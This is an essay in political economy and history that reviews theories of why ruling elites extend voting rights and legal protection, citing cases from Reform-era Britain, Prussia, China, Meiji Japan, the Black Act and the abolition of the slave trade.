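Revolts often fail to produce reform. In the 2000 model, elites can respond to a threat only by redistributing income through taxes or by extending the vote, but real elites can also shoot or imprison people. Acemoglu and Robinson's 2006 book adds repression to the model, and elites choose it when they would lose less by it than by giving up power. This makes the theory more realistic, but knowing that elites face a threat is no longer enough to predict how they will respond.

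Morrison (2011), in *Channeling the “Restless Spirit of Innovation”*, makes this objection about Britain. Earlier revolts there had united elites against concessions, so unrest alone cannot explain why they gave way in 1832. In the Peterloo Massacre of 1819, for example, cavalry charged a crowd demanding reform in Manchester, and Parliament remained unreformed for another thirteen years. Morrison thinks the difference in 1832 was that a long process of administrative reform had weakened the elite's ability to block change.

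Aidt and Franck tested one version of this idea, that Tory governments had lost control of seats they used to fill through the Treasury. When they repeated their analysis without the 14 constituencies that the Treasury controlled, the effect of each riot fell from 0.47 to 0.37 percentage points but remained statistically significant. The riots therefore seem to have affected the election whether or not the Treasury had lost control of those seats. But this result does not explain why elites had stood together during earlier unrest. In 1831 the unrest helped a party that already wanted reform and was already in government, and both conditions may have been necessary.

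### What the vote shows about legal protection

All this evidence is about the right to vote, which Dasgupta and Ziblatt treat as a separate dimension of democratization from the civil liberties that protect people from arbitrary rule. An elite that fears revolt might offer either the vote or those liberties.

The commitment problem applies to courts as well as to taxes. Suppose a frightened elite lets ordinary people sue their landlords but still appoints the judges and writes the laws. Once the danger passes, it can appoint judges who favour landlords, so people have little reason to trust the offer. To be believed, the elite would also have to give up some control over the judges or the laws. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest something similar at the end of their paper, noting that constitutional restrictions can also change the future balance of power.

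After Britain extended the vote to more working-class men in 1867, its governments rewrote labour law in favour of workers. The Ballot Act of 1872 introduced secret voting, which made it harder for landlords and employers to punish people for how they voted. These laws protected ordinary people against the powerful, and the larger working-class electorate is a likely reason for them.

Legal changes could also come before a change of regime, as they did in France. Napoleon III, who had taken power in a coup in 1851, legalized strikes and tolerated trade unions in the 1860s, before the Third Republic replaced his regime. Fear of crowds in the nineteenth century also cannot explain why English freeholders could defend their land in court centuries earlier.

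The theory is even less informative about whether elites would keep honouring rights they had extended. The 2000 model assumes that they cannot take the vote back, which is why the vote works as a commitment. Acemoglu and Robinson defend this assumption by arguing that excluding people becomes hard once they have formed parties. But France introduced universal male suffrage after the revolution of 1848 and took the vote away from 2.8 million men in 1850. If exclusion is hard mainly because the excluded could revolt, the vote protects them only while revolt remains possible. The model cannot show what elites would do if revolt became permanently hopeless, because it assumes that the vote would survive.

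## Extension because elites needed workers, investors and soldiers

A government that could put down any revolt might still want help that it cannot get by force. Holmes (2003) takes this argument from Machiavelli in *Lineages of the Rule of Law*. He writes that rulers sometimes act as if the law bound them, less because they fear rebellion than because they have goals that require willing cooperation. A king who expects an invasion needs soldiers who will fight and taxpayers who will pay. Both are more likely to help if they can predict how he will treat them.

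Holmes explains free speech and parliamentary immunity in a similar way. Rulers need information that only their subjects have, and repression is a poor way to get it. A ruler whom nobody dares to criticise may also overlook dangers.

Holmes admits that the claim sounds almost trivial, since it amounts to saying that rulers accept limits when they see a benefit in them. But it implies that the rule of law should spread or shrink as rulers' goals change, which historians can check. It also suggests that people who have grown rich by plunder and intimidation will resist clear rules, because they would lose their advantage. Holmes drew this conclusion from studying Russia.

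The argument explains predictable government better than equal government. A ruler has a reason to be predictable towards the people whose help he wants, but he could do so while treating everyone else badly.

### When robbery stops paying

In Langtry's model (*Why do elites extend property rights*, 2024), an elite protects more people's property to make everyone else willing to invest. The elite faces no threat of revolt and has no internal quarrels.

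Suppose an elite with n members controls a resource R that belongs to outsiders. If the members take it and divide it, each gets R/n. If they spend it on a public good, such as a road, everyone can use the road at once, and each member gets a benefit of gR. Taking the resource stops paying when

gR ≥ R/n, which is the same as n ≥ 1/g

If g is 0.01, a member of an elite of 50 gets 2 percent of R by taking it and only 1 percent from the road. With 100 members the two are equal, and with more than 100 the road is better.

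Outsiders who expect a small elite to rob them will not bother to produce anything worth stealing. A promise not to rob them will not help, because the elite cannot commit to keeping it. But the elite can admit new members until it is no longer tempted to rob. Langtry assumes that the elite cannot later take back the property rights it has granted.

For example, suppose a society has 1,000 people, each of whom has raw materials worth 10 and can make goods worth another 20. An elite of 50 can rob the other 950 of their raw materials and get 190 per member. If it admits 50 more people, the remaining 900 start producing and have 30 each. Spending that total of 27,000 on a public good is worth 270 to each elite member, so the original elite gains by sharing its rights.

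Now suppose the raw materials are worth 20 instead of 10. Each member of the elite gets 380 from robbery and 360 from extending property rights, so the elite keeps robbing. In Langtry's model, an elite is less likely to extend rights when it can seize more wealth that nobody had to work for.

The extension also stops at 100 people. Langtry states as a general result that the elite will never extend property rights to everyone, because each new member leaves one fewer outsider to exploit. The 900 outsiders in the example can use the road but still lose everything they make. An outsider who produces one more unit of goods gets back only 0.01 of it, so he will make an extra unit of effort only if it produces at least 100 units of goods. Probably few people would invest on those terms. The model is more convincing about why a small elite would grow than about why law would reach the people below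 it.

### Courts for investors in China

Langtry's main example is China after 1978. The Communist Party broke up collective farms and allowed new businesses in the countryside, which gave many more people control over what they produced. It did not give them the vote, and Langtry thinks its leaders mainly wanted economic growth. This is hard to explain with theories in which elites make concessions by handing over political power.

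In *Tying the Autocrat's Hands* (2015), the political scientist Yuhua Wang argues that China developed a partial rule of law, in which courts became fairer in commercial disputes but not in political ones. Domestic firms with friends in the party could protect themselves without good courts, but foreign investors often had no such friends and could invest in another country instead. Wang found that commercial courts were better in places that relied more on foreign investors.

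The same government could therefore offer impartial justice to someone suing over a contract and refuse it to someone who had criticised the party. North and colleagues' distinction between the activities that law regulates and the people it covers helps describe this. A Chinese citizen might have had impersonal law as a business owner but not as a dissident, because the government wanted him to invest but did not want him to express his opinions.

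### Serfs and water mills in Prussia

Workers can rarely move as easily as foreign capital, but they can work badly. In *Structural Change, Elite Capitalism, and the Emergence of Labor Emancipation*, Ashraf, Cinnirella and colleagues (2024) argue that this ability helped end serfdom in nineteenth-century Prussia.

Punishment is a poor way to get careful work from people, because fear makes them worse at tasks that need skill and attention. At an ironworks on the Landsberg estate in Westphalia, serfs carted wood and ore, while experienced charcoal burners earned high wages. Suppose a lord's workshops produce 100 with serfs, who need 30 to live on, leaving him 70. If he frees them and has to pay half of output in wages, he gains only if output rises above 140. This is more likely if he owns a lot of equipment, because careful work then adds more to output.

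A royal edict of 1807 promised all Prussians equality before the law and ended serfs' personal subjection from 1810. But most peasants still owed their lords labour and had to pay to end this obligation. An ordinance of 1821 set the price at 25 times the annual value of these duties, payable in money or land. Lords had enough influence over the officials to speed up or delay the settlements.

Ashraf and colleagues compared 261 counties, using the number of water mills per person in 1819 to measure how much industrial capital the lords owned. Lords freed a larger share of their serfs between 1821 and 1848 in counties with more mills per person. A one standard deviation increase in mills went with an increase of about a quarter of a standard deviation in emancipation, and the link was only slightly weaker after they allowed for other likely causes.

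Peasants also paid less for their freedom where there were more mills. If they had been buying it to take better jobs elsewhere, they would have been willing to pay more, and the price should have been higher. The lower price suggests that the lords themselves wanted the peasants freed.

However, when Ashraf and colleagues compared counties only with others in the same province, the link between mills and emancipation shrank by more than half and was no longer statistically significant. They argue that this comparison discards useful variation in an already rough measure of capital. The link with prices persisted.

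They also compared their explanation with others. Mills accounted for about 11 percent of the variation that their analysis could explain, urbanization for about 10 percent and social uprisings for less than 1 percent. The last figure is weak evidence about fear of revolt, because Prussia had almost no peasant uprisings between the reforms and 1848.

The freed workers could not easily leave. Until 1842, moving permanently to another municipality required a permit and a large fee, and many peasants kept too little land to live on. Lords could therefore free their serfs without losing their workforce. The mills also cannot explain the edict of 1807, which government reformers issued after Napoleon defeated Prussia. Lords' need for careful workers may explain why some peasants escaped forced labour sooner than others, but the legal reform came first.

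### Wives and daughters

In *Women's Liberation* (2009), the economists Matthias Doepke and Michèle Tertilt ask why men gave married women legal rights when only men could vote. Under English common law, a wife's earnings belonged to her husband. A man might like having this power over his own wife but had reason to dislike other men having it over his daughters.

Doepke and Tertilt add that mothers care more than fathers about their children's welfare, so families invest more in education when wives have more power. As industry made education more valuable, each man had more to gain from other men's wives having rights, since their children would marry his. To secure those rights, he needed a law that applied to every husband, including himself.

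Parliament gave wives control of their earnings in 1870 and broader property rights in 1882, decades before any woman could vote in a parliamentary election. This fits the idea that men could gain from extending legal protection while keeping political power. But women had also campaigned for these laws, and we cannot tell from the order of events how much was due to their influence and how much to men's concern for their daughters.

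### Soldiers and equality before the law

Governments can conscript men, but making them fight well is harder. In *War and Endogenous Democracy* (2008), the economists Davide Ticchi and Andrea Vindigni argue that soldiers fight harder if they expect to share in what they are defending. Elites who promise soldiers a share after the war have trouble being believed, as do elites who make promises because they fear a revolt. In both cases, giving people the vote makes the promise more credible.

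The political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage found in *The Conscription of Wealth* (2010) that countries that raised mass armies in the First World War increased taxes on the rich much more than countries that did not. This shows that mass war can change what governments demand of the rich, but not that it extends legal protection to everyone else.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2020), in *A Theory of Equality Before the Law*, address legal protection directly. They ask why elites would submit to the same punishments as everyone else. In their model, people work or fight partly because others will stop cooperating with them if they shirk, and partly because the state will punish them. Let B be the benefit each person gets from everybody's efforts, δ the weight he gives to the future (between 0 and 1), and g the punishment. The most effort that anyone can be induced to make is

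δB + g for ordinary people, and δB for elites who are above the law

If elites accept the punishment too, they can be relied on to do more. Their extra effort increases B, so ordinary people have more to lose by shirking and also do more. Elites gain if B increases by more than their extra effort.

This implies that elites should favour equality when additional effort becomes more valuable, such as when a stronger country threatens to invade. Greater prosperity does not have the same effect, because it also makes the elite's existing privileges more rewarding. Elites should favour equality less when they can punish people more severely, because they can then get so much effort by force that the extra effort from equality is worth less to them.

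Japan is Acemoglu and Wolitzky's best example of military need. American warships arrived in 1853 and forced the country to open its ports to trade. At the time, only the samurai, a hereditary warrior class, could bear arms. The reformers who took power in 1868 disarmed them and recruited an army from all classes. They also let samurai marry commoners and gave farmers legal titles to their land. The constitution that took effect in 1890 promised due process and private property to all Japanese.

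Fear of revolt is unlikely to explain the reforms, because commoners had made few demands for equality and did not threaten revolution. Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite the historian Mark Ravina, who thinks the reformers saw conscription and legal equality as connected. But the reformers may also have wanted to disarm the samurai because armed rivals were dangerous. The reforms left most samurai worse off, so the elite as a whole did not choose to give up its privileges.

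Acemoglu and Wolitzky also assume in their model that the state automatically punishes whomever the law requires it to punish. They recognise that in practice somebody has to make the police and judges independent enough to punish the powerful, a problem that was important in the history of law among elites, but they leave it for later work.

### When need leads to coercion

A need for workers can also lead elites to take away workers' freedom. When labour became scarce in Europe after the Black Death, English landowners obtained the Statute of Labourers, which let them compel people to work at fixed wages. Over the following centuries, lords in much of eastern Europe went further and tied peasants to their estates.

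The economist Evsey Domar explained in *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* (1970) why a shortage of workers might lead to serfdom. A country can have any two of free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work, but not all three. If land is plentiful, peasants can farm for themselves, and nobody will pay a landlord rent unless the government stops them leaving. Domar's main example was Russia, where the need for soldiers helped to create serfdom. The government supported its cavalrymen with grants of land. The land was worth little without peasants to work it, so the government gradually took away the peasants' right to move.

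Scarce labour cannot be the whole explanation, because it led to serfdom in eastern Europe while serfdom was disappearing in the west. In *Agrarian Class Structure and Economic Development in Pre-Industrial Europe* (1976), the historian Robert Brenner attributed the difference to the balance of power between lords and peasants. Western lords also wanted to keep their workers, but village communities there were often better organized to resist.

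Industry did not necessarily favour free labour either. In Britain, leaving a job in breach of contract was a crime until 1875, and courts could send workers to prison for it. Parliament passed a series of acts that extended criminal penalties to workers in new industries, according to Naidu and Yuchtman's *Web Appendix to "Coercive Contract Enforcement"*. In *Coercive contract enforcement*, Naidu and Yuchtman (2013) found that booms in textiles, iron and coal raised demand for labour and led to more prosecutions.

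A greater need for workers can lead an employer to coerce them instead of hiring free labour. Suppose a free worker produces goods worth 100 and competition for workers brings his wage to 60, leaving his employer 40. A coerced worker produces goods worth 70 and costs 20 to feed and 15 to guard, leaving 35, so the employer prefers free labour. If the price of the goods then doubles, the free worker's output is worth 200, but he can demand 120, which leaves 80. The coerced worker's output is worth 140 and he still costs 35, which leaves 105, so the employer now prefers coercion.

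The result depends on the kind of work. If a coerced worker did careful work so badly that he produced goods worth only 40 at the original price, free labour would still be more profitable after the price doubled, earning 80 against 45. This may be why industry could encourage emancipation on Prussian estates and the prosecution of workers in Britain. The Prussian lords wanted better work from people who could hardly leave, while British employers wanted to stop workers leaving for better wages.

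### What need has to be combined with

*The Economics of Labor Coercion* (2011), an earlier paper by Acemoglu and Wolitzky, separates two effects of scarce labour. Scarcity makes each worker's output more valuable, which encourages employers to use more coercion, but it also gives workers better alternatives, which makes coercion harder and more expensive. Scarcity leads to freedom only if the second effect is stronger.

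The powerful can often influence how good those alternatives are. Ashraf and colleagues cite research on eighteenth-century Denmark, where farmhands' wages fell sharply after the government brought back restrictions on movement. They also cite a study of sugar plantations in the British Caribbean that found coercion declined as planters lost the power to close off other ways of making a living.

Elites' need for people leads to legal protection only if those people can withhold what elites want and force is a poor substitute for their consent. People can withhold it by leaving or by working carelessly, which can be effective even when they cannot leave. Workers who can do neither may be indispensable and still have no rights. Apartheid South Africa, for instance, depended on black workers while controlling where they could live and work.

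Workers can also use political power to end coercion by employers. British workers could be imprisoned for breaking an employment contract until 1875, eight years after the Second Reform Act gave many of them the vote. Naidu and Yuchtman found that wages rose more after the repeal in counties that had had more prosecutions. This suggests that criminal penalties had held wages down, which gave employers a reason to keep them, so employers' need for workers does not explain the repeal.

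Elites' need for workers, investors and soldiers also does not explain why courts protect people who are too old or ill to work, fight or invest. Workers may insist on protection for their parents, and a government may find it cheaper to protect everyone than to work out who is useful. Both reasons apply only if enough people are useful to make the law worth having.

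## Extension as a move in rivalry among elites

Members of an elite compete with one another for office, contracts and favourable laws. Some of them may gain by giving outsiders the vote, even if the outsiders could never stage a revolt and nobody needs their work more than before. The new voters may help one faction defeat another, or change how politicians treat existing voters.

### Why voters might want more voters

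When few people can vote, a politician can win by giving jobs, contracts or money to just over half of them. Lizzeri and Persico (2004), in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?*, argue that this strategy can leave most of the elite worse off, and that adding voters makes it less effective.

Suppose an elite of 100 people has all the votes, and the government has a budget of 100. One politician promises to spend it on a sewer that would be worth 1.5 to each person in the country. His rival promises to divide the money among 51 voters, who would get about 1.96 each. The rival wins and nobody builds the sewer. Members of the elite get 1 on average instead of 1.5, and 49 of them get nothing.

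If the elite gives the vote to 200 more people, the rival has to buy 151 votes and can pay only about 0.66 for each, so voters prefer the sewer. Every member of the original elite then gets 1.5. The new voters also benefit, but the elite could have admitted them without caring about their welfare.

The elite gains from a larger electorate only if the sewer's value falls within a certain range. At a value of 0.8, the larger electorate would still choose the sewer, but the elite would be worse off than before. At a value of 2, the sewer would win even if only the elite could vote, so the elite would have no reason to add voters.

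In this example, the 51 people who were getting 1.96 are a majority of the elite, and they lose if they get 1.5 instead. They would vote against the extension unless they were unsure of being among the 51 next time.

In Lizzeri and Persico's full model, the people who gain from the old franchise can be a minority. Voters have party loyalties as well as material interests, so parties direct money to the groups most likely to switch sides. If public goods are valuable enough, parties spend most of the budget on them and give the rest to a few swing voters. Everyone else in the elite gets none of this money and would prefer more spending on public goods. A party that offered this under the old franchise would lose more swing voters than it gained from its opponent's loyal supporters. A larger electorate makes the offer worthwhile, so a majority of the elite favours extension while the swing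 voters oppose it.

### Sewers and poor relief

British cities badly needed public works. Cholera killed 32,000 people in 1831 and 1832, and life expectancy in large provincial cities was only 29 years in the 1830s. Rich people could not escape disease by living in better districts. The statistician William Farr warned in 1838 that epidemics from the east end of London travelled west and killed people there. The councils that ran many towns chose their own members, and some leased them town land cheaply. In 1835 Parliament replaced these councils with ones elected by local taxpayers.

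Lizzeri and Persico report that local governments' share of public spending rose from 17 percent in 1790 to 41 percent in 1890. Much of the increase paid for sewers, clean water and paved streets. Spending on poor relief fell from 2 percent of national income in 1820 to less than 1 percent for most of the rest of the century. This counts against the theory that elites extended the vote as a promise to redistribute income, although workers may have gained in other ways, such as when strikes were legalized.

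The rules for voting on poor relief are even harder to reconcile with that theory. In some parishes, poor people could attend the meetings that decided how much relief to pay. Laws passed in 1818–19 and 1834 gave the wealthiest property owners up to six votes each in these decisions. Parliament therefore reduced poorer people's control over relief in the same years that it widened the franchise for Parliament and town councils.

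Some reformers also said they wanted to end patronage. In 1822 Lord John Russell showed the Commons how members had voted on spending he considered wasteful. Those from boroughs with fewer than 500 people had supported it by 19 to 1, while those from boroughs with more than 5,000 had opposed it by 66 to 47. But Russell later gave fear of radicalism as a reason for reform too.

The timing fits less well. Some historians think investment in public health took off only after 1867, because the shopkeepers with influence on the earlier councils did not want to pay for it. Growing cities would also have needed more sewers regardless of who could vote. Other theories predict the same pattern of spending, including those described in *The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform*, in which elites extend the vote because they cannot pay for a valuable project alone. Lizzeri and Persico themselves think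 fear of revolution also mattered.

It is also unclear how far their argument applies to courts. Because cholera spreads, a sewer protects a rich family partly by protecting its poor neighbours, but judges can settle disputes among the rich while turning everyone else away.

### Landlords against industrialists

Lizzeri and Persico assume that new voters do not favour either party. Llavador and Oxoby (2004), in *Partisan Competition, Growth and the Franchise*, instead assume that parties extend the vote to people who will support their policies.

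In the model, one party represents landlords and the other represents capitalists. They disagree about taxes to fund things that help industry, such as railways and schools. Landlords want none, capitalists want some, and industrial workers want more than the typical capitalist does because the spending raises their wages. Farm workers benefit less and want lower taxes than industrial workers. The party in power can change the income a worker needs to vote, but it cannot take the vote from landlords or capitalists.

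Suppose there are 40 landlords and 60 capitalists. If only they can vote, the landlords pull taxes below what the typical capitalist wants. The capitalists' party can fix this by admitting 40 industrial workers, who balance the landlords and give the typical capitalist the deciding vote. It will not admit more workers, because they would push taxes too high.

If the landlords' party is in power, it may prefer to let everyone vote. Suppose the country also has 100 industrial workers and 300 farm workers, and the farm workers side with the landlords. Universal suffrage would give the landlords' side 340 votes against 160. A partial extension would not help the party, because industrial workers earn more than farm workers and would meet a lower income requirement first. But if landlords already outnumbered capitalists, their party would keep all workers from voting.

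This could explain why conservatives sometimes extended the vote further than liberals wanted. Bismarck introduced universal male suffrage in northern Germany in 1867 and in the new empire in 1871, when the workers' movement was still small. He expected peasants to vote as their landlords wished and outnumber the liberals. Chilean conservatives supported a wider franchise in 1874 for a similar reason. In 1848, Swiss liberals, who wanted a national market, extended the vote less widely than conservatives had proposed. According to Llavador and Oxoby, Switzerland faced no threat of revolution at the time.

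Rivalry explains these cases better than fear of revolt does. *Democracy by Mistake* cites a 2012 study by Art that examined 16 Western democratizations. The study found significant evidence that fear of revolution prompted the extension in only two of them, and ambiguous evidence in three more. Rivalry also fits Przeworski's conclusion about why parties later gave women the vote.

Llavador and Oxoby are less convincing on economic growth. They put Germany after 1867 among the countries whose conservative governments did little to promote industry, yet by 1914 Germany was one of the world's leading industrial economies.

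### Stopping early and removing voters

A faction that wants outsiders for their votes has no reason to admit more of them than it needs. Denmark's Liberals campaigned for democracy before they took power in 1901, but then blocked further changes to the franchise because the new voters would probably have supported the Social Democrats.

Even in the sewer example, the elite has little reason to admit everyone. Adding 32 voters would be enough, because a majority would then be 67 people and the rival could offer each of them only 1.49. In Lizzeri and Persico's full model, the majority that favours extension prefers a larger extension, since each group of new voters leads parties to spend more on public goods. But Lizzeri and Persico add that an elite able to choose among outsiders would "cherry-pick" those least likely to sell their votes, who would tend to be wealthier.

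The same rivalry gives parties a reason to remove voters. France's conservatives cut back the franchise in 1850 after shopkeepers and professionals organized and won 21 of 30 by-elections. According to Llavador and Oxoby, Canada's Conservatives restricted the franchise in 1885 to protect their tariffs against the United States, and the Liberals reversed much of this in 1898. White politicians in the American South removed black voters from the rolls. People who got the vote because they were useful to one party could lose it when another party took power, unless they had another way to defend it.

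### Protection from the state

A new group may also become rich enough to challenge the old elite. Ansell and Samuels argue in *Inequality and Democratisation* that industrialists and merchants without political power feared that the state would take their property. In their view, this fear shaped democratization more than the old elite's fear that the poor would vote for higher taxes.

Suppose the government takes 30 percent of a merchant's income. He could join a rebellion that would cost him 20 and has an even chance of ending these seizures. If his income is 100, he can expect to save 15 by rebelling, which is less than the cost, so he stays at home. If his income rises to 200, he can expect to save 30, and the rebellion becomes worthwhile. Ansell and Samuels add that a richer middle class is also more likely to win, which gives the old elite a reason to share power before anyone rebels.

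If this is right, democracy should become more likely when industry makes some people rich while most stay poor, even though incomes become less equal. Ansell and Samuels compare Britain in 1867 with China in 1880 using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same income and 1 if one person has all of it. Britain's was 0.51, while China's was only 0.24 because nearly everyone was poor. Unequal landholding should make democracy less likely, because it strengthens the old elite.

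They tested this with data on up to 55 countries between 1850 and 1993. Moving from very low to very high income inequality made a country four to six times more likely to democratize in a given year. A similar increase in rural inequality, their measure of how unequally land was held, made it eight to twelve times less likely. But neither result was statistically significant once they controlled for lasting differences between countries and changes that affected all countries in the same year. Their income data measured only overall inequality, so they could not tell whether industrialists in particular had become richer.

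This explanation is closer to the rule of law than the others, because the new rich want limits on what the state can do to them. But those limits might protect only people with property. Income inequality mostly helped full autocracies become partial democracies, and had little effect on whether partial democracies became full ones. In the model, the middle class may seek help from the masses to improve its chances of winning, but it must then accept the higher taxes the masses would choose.

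Britain in 1867 is a poor example of the theory. Many middle-class men had been able to vote since 1832, so their need for protection does not explain why Parliament extended the vote to workers.

### The Second Reform Act

The 1867 Act is easier to explain as the result of a contest between two parties. Gladstone introduced a moderate reform bill for the Liberal government in 1866, but some Liberals joined the Conservatives to defeat it. The government resigned, and Lord Derby formed a Conservative government without a majority in the Commons. The next year Disraeli, who led the Conservatives there, introduced his own bill and accepted amendments that gave the vote to many more people than Gladstone had proposed.

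Lizzeri and Persico cite the historian Gertrude Himmelfarb, who thought the Conservatives supported a wider franchise because they assumed the people were Conservative. But the Liberals won the 1868 election, which Acemoglu and Robinson treat as evidence against the partisan explanation. The Act increased the electorate by 145 percent in the boroughs but only 45 percent in the counties, where the Conservatives were strongest.

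But Disraeli's election defeat does not show what he expected when he introduced the bill. His party was in a minority, and the Liberals would probably have passed a reform of their own if he had done nothing. By introducing the bill themselves, the Conservatives could at least influence the details, and they went on to win the election of 1874.

The Reform Act of 1867 contradicts Llavador and Oxoby's model, although they present Britain as one of their best cases. In the model, a party of landlords would either keep workers from voting or give all of them the vote. The Conservatives, the landlords' party, instead gave the vote mainly to urban workers. Gladstone's Liberals extended it to most farm labourers in 1884.

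Fear may also have played a part. The Hyde Park riots took place between the two bills, which could explain why neither party dropped the issue. The Act may have gone so far because the parties were competing with each other.

### Extension by miscalculation

Derby called the 1867 reform "a leap in the dark". In *Democracy by Mistake*, Treisman argues that rulers often misjudged where their choices would lead. He rated how well each theory fitted the historical evidence on 316 episodes of democratization. Lizzeri and Persico's theory about patronage probably fitted only 1 or 2 percent of cases, although he notes that they were explaining extensions of the vote, a narrower question. At least one of the theories in which rulers deliberately share power probably fitted 22 to 39 percent, depending on how he defined democratization. Mistakes by rulers probably contributed to 67 to 85 percent.

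Some rulers were too confident. General Pinochet of Chile lost a referendum he had expected to win, and General Galtieri of Argentina started a war and was defeated. Franco's supporters in Spain trusted his chosen successor, Juan Carlos, to preserve the regime, but he helped to dismantle it. Gorbachev made concessions to strengthen the Soviet system, but they weakened it.

Treisman counts a choice as a mistake if the ruler had a better option given the real odds, even if he could not have known those odds. By this definition, a choice can turn out badly without being a mistake, so Disraeli's defeat in 1868 does not show that he made a mistake. A Conservative government that refused reform might have done worse.

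The definition is still broad, and Treisman had to judge for himself what the odds had been. He also studied only cases that ended in democracy. Rulers who stayed in power may have made just as many mistakes, so his figures cannot show how much such mistakes raised the chance of democratization.

A ruler's mistake also does not explain why the people who replaced him gave rights to anyone else. Treisman accepts that democracy followed only where other conditions allowed it. But if his account is right, many elites lost power because they misjudged their opponents or their own popularity. Better information might have kept some of them in power, though not those who were too confident to use it.

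## Extension driven by moral conviction and by law's own generality

The powerful gain from extending rights when they fear revolt, need workers or compete with other elites. Moral conviction and the general language of law may lead them to extend rights even against their own interests.

### The Black Act

In May 1723 the British Parliament created about fifty new capital offences in a single law, with hardly any debate. The law was called the Black Act, after poachers who blackened their faces to hunt deer. These offences included hunting deer in the king's forests, maiming cattle, cutting down trees in an orchard and sending a letter demanding money or venison. If the Privy Council ordered a suspect to surrender and he did not, a court could sentence him to death without a trial.

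Judges soon widened the Act, so that going armed or in disguise could be enough for a death sentence. In 1736 the authorities hanged Thomas Reynolds, a collier who had joined a riot against toll roads. His offence under the Act was carrying a pickaxe while disguised in a woman's gown and straw hat.

The historian E. P. Thompson concluded in *Whigs and Hunters* (1975) that a small group of landowners and ministers had used the Act to protect their own property and status. He was a Marxist, and his evidence seemed to show that law was simply a weapon of the ruling class, yet he ended the book by calling the rule of law "an unqualified human good".

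### Why unjust law had to look just

Thompson's explanation starts in the seventeenth century, when landowners used the law to restrain the king. Their descendants inherited the resulting rules and relied on them to keep their estates together. They also displayed their authority mainly through courts and public hangings, much less through soldiers.

Law can persuade people to accept their rulers only if it seems fair. Thompson argued that it can seem fair only by following its own rules and, "on occasion, by actually being just". Some judges and lawyers also came to believe in those rules. Tenants with customary rights therefore won occasional cases, and the government lost some prosecutions of radicals. Even the Black Act had limits. A court convicted Thomas Ross in 1800 of breaking the banks of two fish ponds, but the judges decided that the Act did not apply because he had wanted to steal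 the fish and had no malice towards their owner.

Thompson thought this helped to explain the reforms of 1832. Britain's rulers could either keep power by force or obey their own constitution. They tried some repression, including at Peterloo, but gave way because they did not want to repudiate 150 years of claims about the law. The theory that elites reform out of fear does not easily explain why they sometimes make concessions and sometimes shoot, and Thompson's idea would fill that gap. But he gave it only a few sentences. He also wrote that the old legal order had rested on an "equilibrium of class forces", which had changed by the time of the reforms, so his account still requires pressure from below.

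Hay (1975), in *Property, Authority and the Criminal Law*, drew a bleaker conclusion from similar evidence. Between 1688 and 1820 the number of capital statutes grew from about 50 to over 200, and almost all of them protected property. Yet courts dismissed cases over trivial errors, such as calling the accused a "farmer" when the approved term was "yeoman". In 1760 the authorities hanged Lord Ferrers for killing his steward, and decades later writers were still citing his death as proof that the law treated rich and poor alike. Hay thought such cases helped persuade poor people to accept a legal system that mostly protected the rich.

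Hay accepted that the protection was sometimes real, but he also showed that Parliament limited it when it got in the way. Jurors had to own property, yet even they could not be relied on to convict poachers and smugglers, so Parliament had magistrates and excise commissioners try those cases without a jury. The government also moved Reynolds's case out of Herefordshire, where local people supported the rioters. Elites may have tolerated defeat in court mainly when little was at stake. The acquittal of leading radicals in 1794 is harder to explain this way, although Parliament passed new repressive laws the following year.

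Other Marxists thought that Thompson had conceded too much. He summarized their view as being that the rule of law is "only another mask for the rule of a class", and replied that rulers who have to follow bad rules are still less dangerous than rulers who follow none. Cole (2001), in *An Unqualified Human Good*, says that many of Thompson's colleagues on the left ostracized him for this. Cole thinks they misread him, because he meant only that legal rules should constrain rulers, whatever the rules contained. This is a good defence of Thompson, but it makes his claim less useful for explaining extension, because a ruler could obey every rule of a legal system that left most people unprotected.

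The rulers' need to look fair also had a material cause. England had no regular police force, and according to a review of Thompson's book in The New York Review of Books, smuggling gangs terrorized the coastal Sussex countryside. Hay quotes the clergyman William Paley, who warned rulers in 1785 that "physical strength resides in the governed". Because the rulers could not coerce most of their subjects, they had to persuade them. With a large and reliable police force, they would have had less reason to care what poor people thought of the courts, though judges who believed in the law might still have upheld it.

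### Giving up the slave trade

British abolition is better evidence that moral conviction can make powerful people act against their interests. Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807 and in 1833 passed a law to free the slaves in Britain's Caribbean colonies. The navy also tried to stop other countries' slave ships until the Atlantic trade ended in 1867.

The historian Eric Williams argued in 1944 that slavery in the sugar islands was already declining and that abolition served British capitalism. The political scientists Kaufmann and Pape (1999), in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, consider this view discredited, citing Seymour Drescher and other historians. The decline seems to have followed abolition rather than caused it. British ships carried 52 percent of the slaves transported between 1791 and 1805, and British colonies produced 55 percent of the world's sugar in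 1805–06, and both shares were rising. In the 35 years after abolition, sugar production in the British West Indies fell by nearly 25 percent, while production in competing slave economies rose by more than 210 percent.

Kaufmann and Pape estimate that Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade cost it an average of 1.78 percent of national income a year from 1808 to 1867. About 5,000 British people also died, mainly from disease. For comparison, rich countries' development aid averaged 0.23 percent of national income between 1975 and 1996, excluding aid that had to be spent on the donor's own goods.

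The estimate is uncertain because it depends largely on how much Britain would have traded if it had kept importing slaves, which nobody can observe. Lost trade makes up most of the total, including 0.55 percentage points for the slave trade itself and 0.54 for exports to the British West Indies. The navy, diplomacy and courts account for only 0.05 points. The items that Kaufmann and Pape list also add up to 1.95 percent, not 1.78.

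There is better evidence that opponents of slavery knew they would lose money. In 1789, 769 cutlers in Sheffield petitioned against the slave trade and said they expected to lose exports to Africa. In 1833 Parliament agreed to compensate slave owners with £20 million, which was expected to require a 4 percent rise in taxes for ten years. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) reports that Gwee and Tan studied parliamentary votes on ending the naval patrols and found that ideology was the main reason for supporting the patrols.

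Slave revolts may also have contributed to abolition. A revolt broke out in Jamaica in 1831, and the following year the abolitionist Thomas Buxton warned the House of Commons of civil war in the colonies if slavery continued. Kaufmann and Pape give more weight to the planters' response. The planters' militias killed hundreds of black people and burned Methodist and Baptist churches, which disgusted much of the British public.

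Fear of revolt may have hastened emancipation, but it does not explain why the British navy chased slave ships bound for Cuba and Brazil, since the captives on board posed no threat to Britain. In the 1790s, fear of revolution had delayed abolition, because conservatives frightened by events in France opposed any reform.

### Conviction and votes

Believing that slavery was wrong was not enough to make people act. Kaufmann and Pape write that by the middle of the eighteenth century most Britons had long considered it immoral, because it violated a right to liberty that belonged to all men. Yet no significant movement against it existed before the 1780s. For decades, people had held the general principle without applying it to the colonies.

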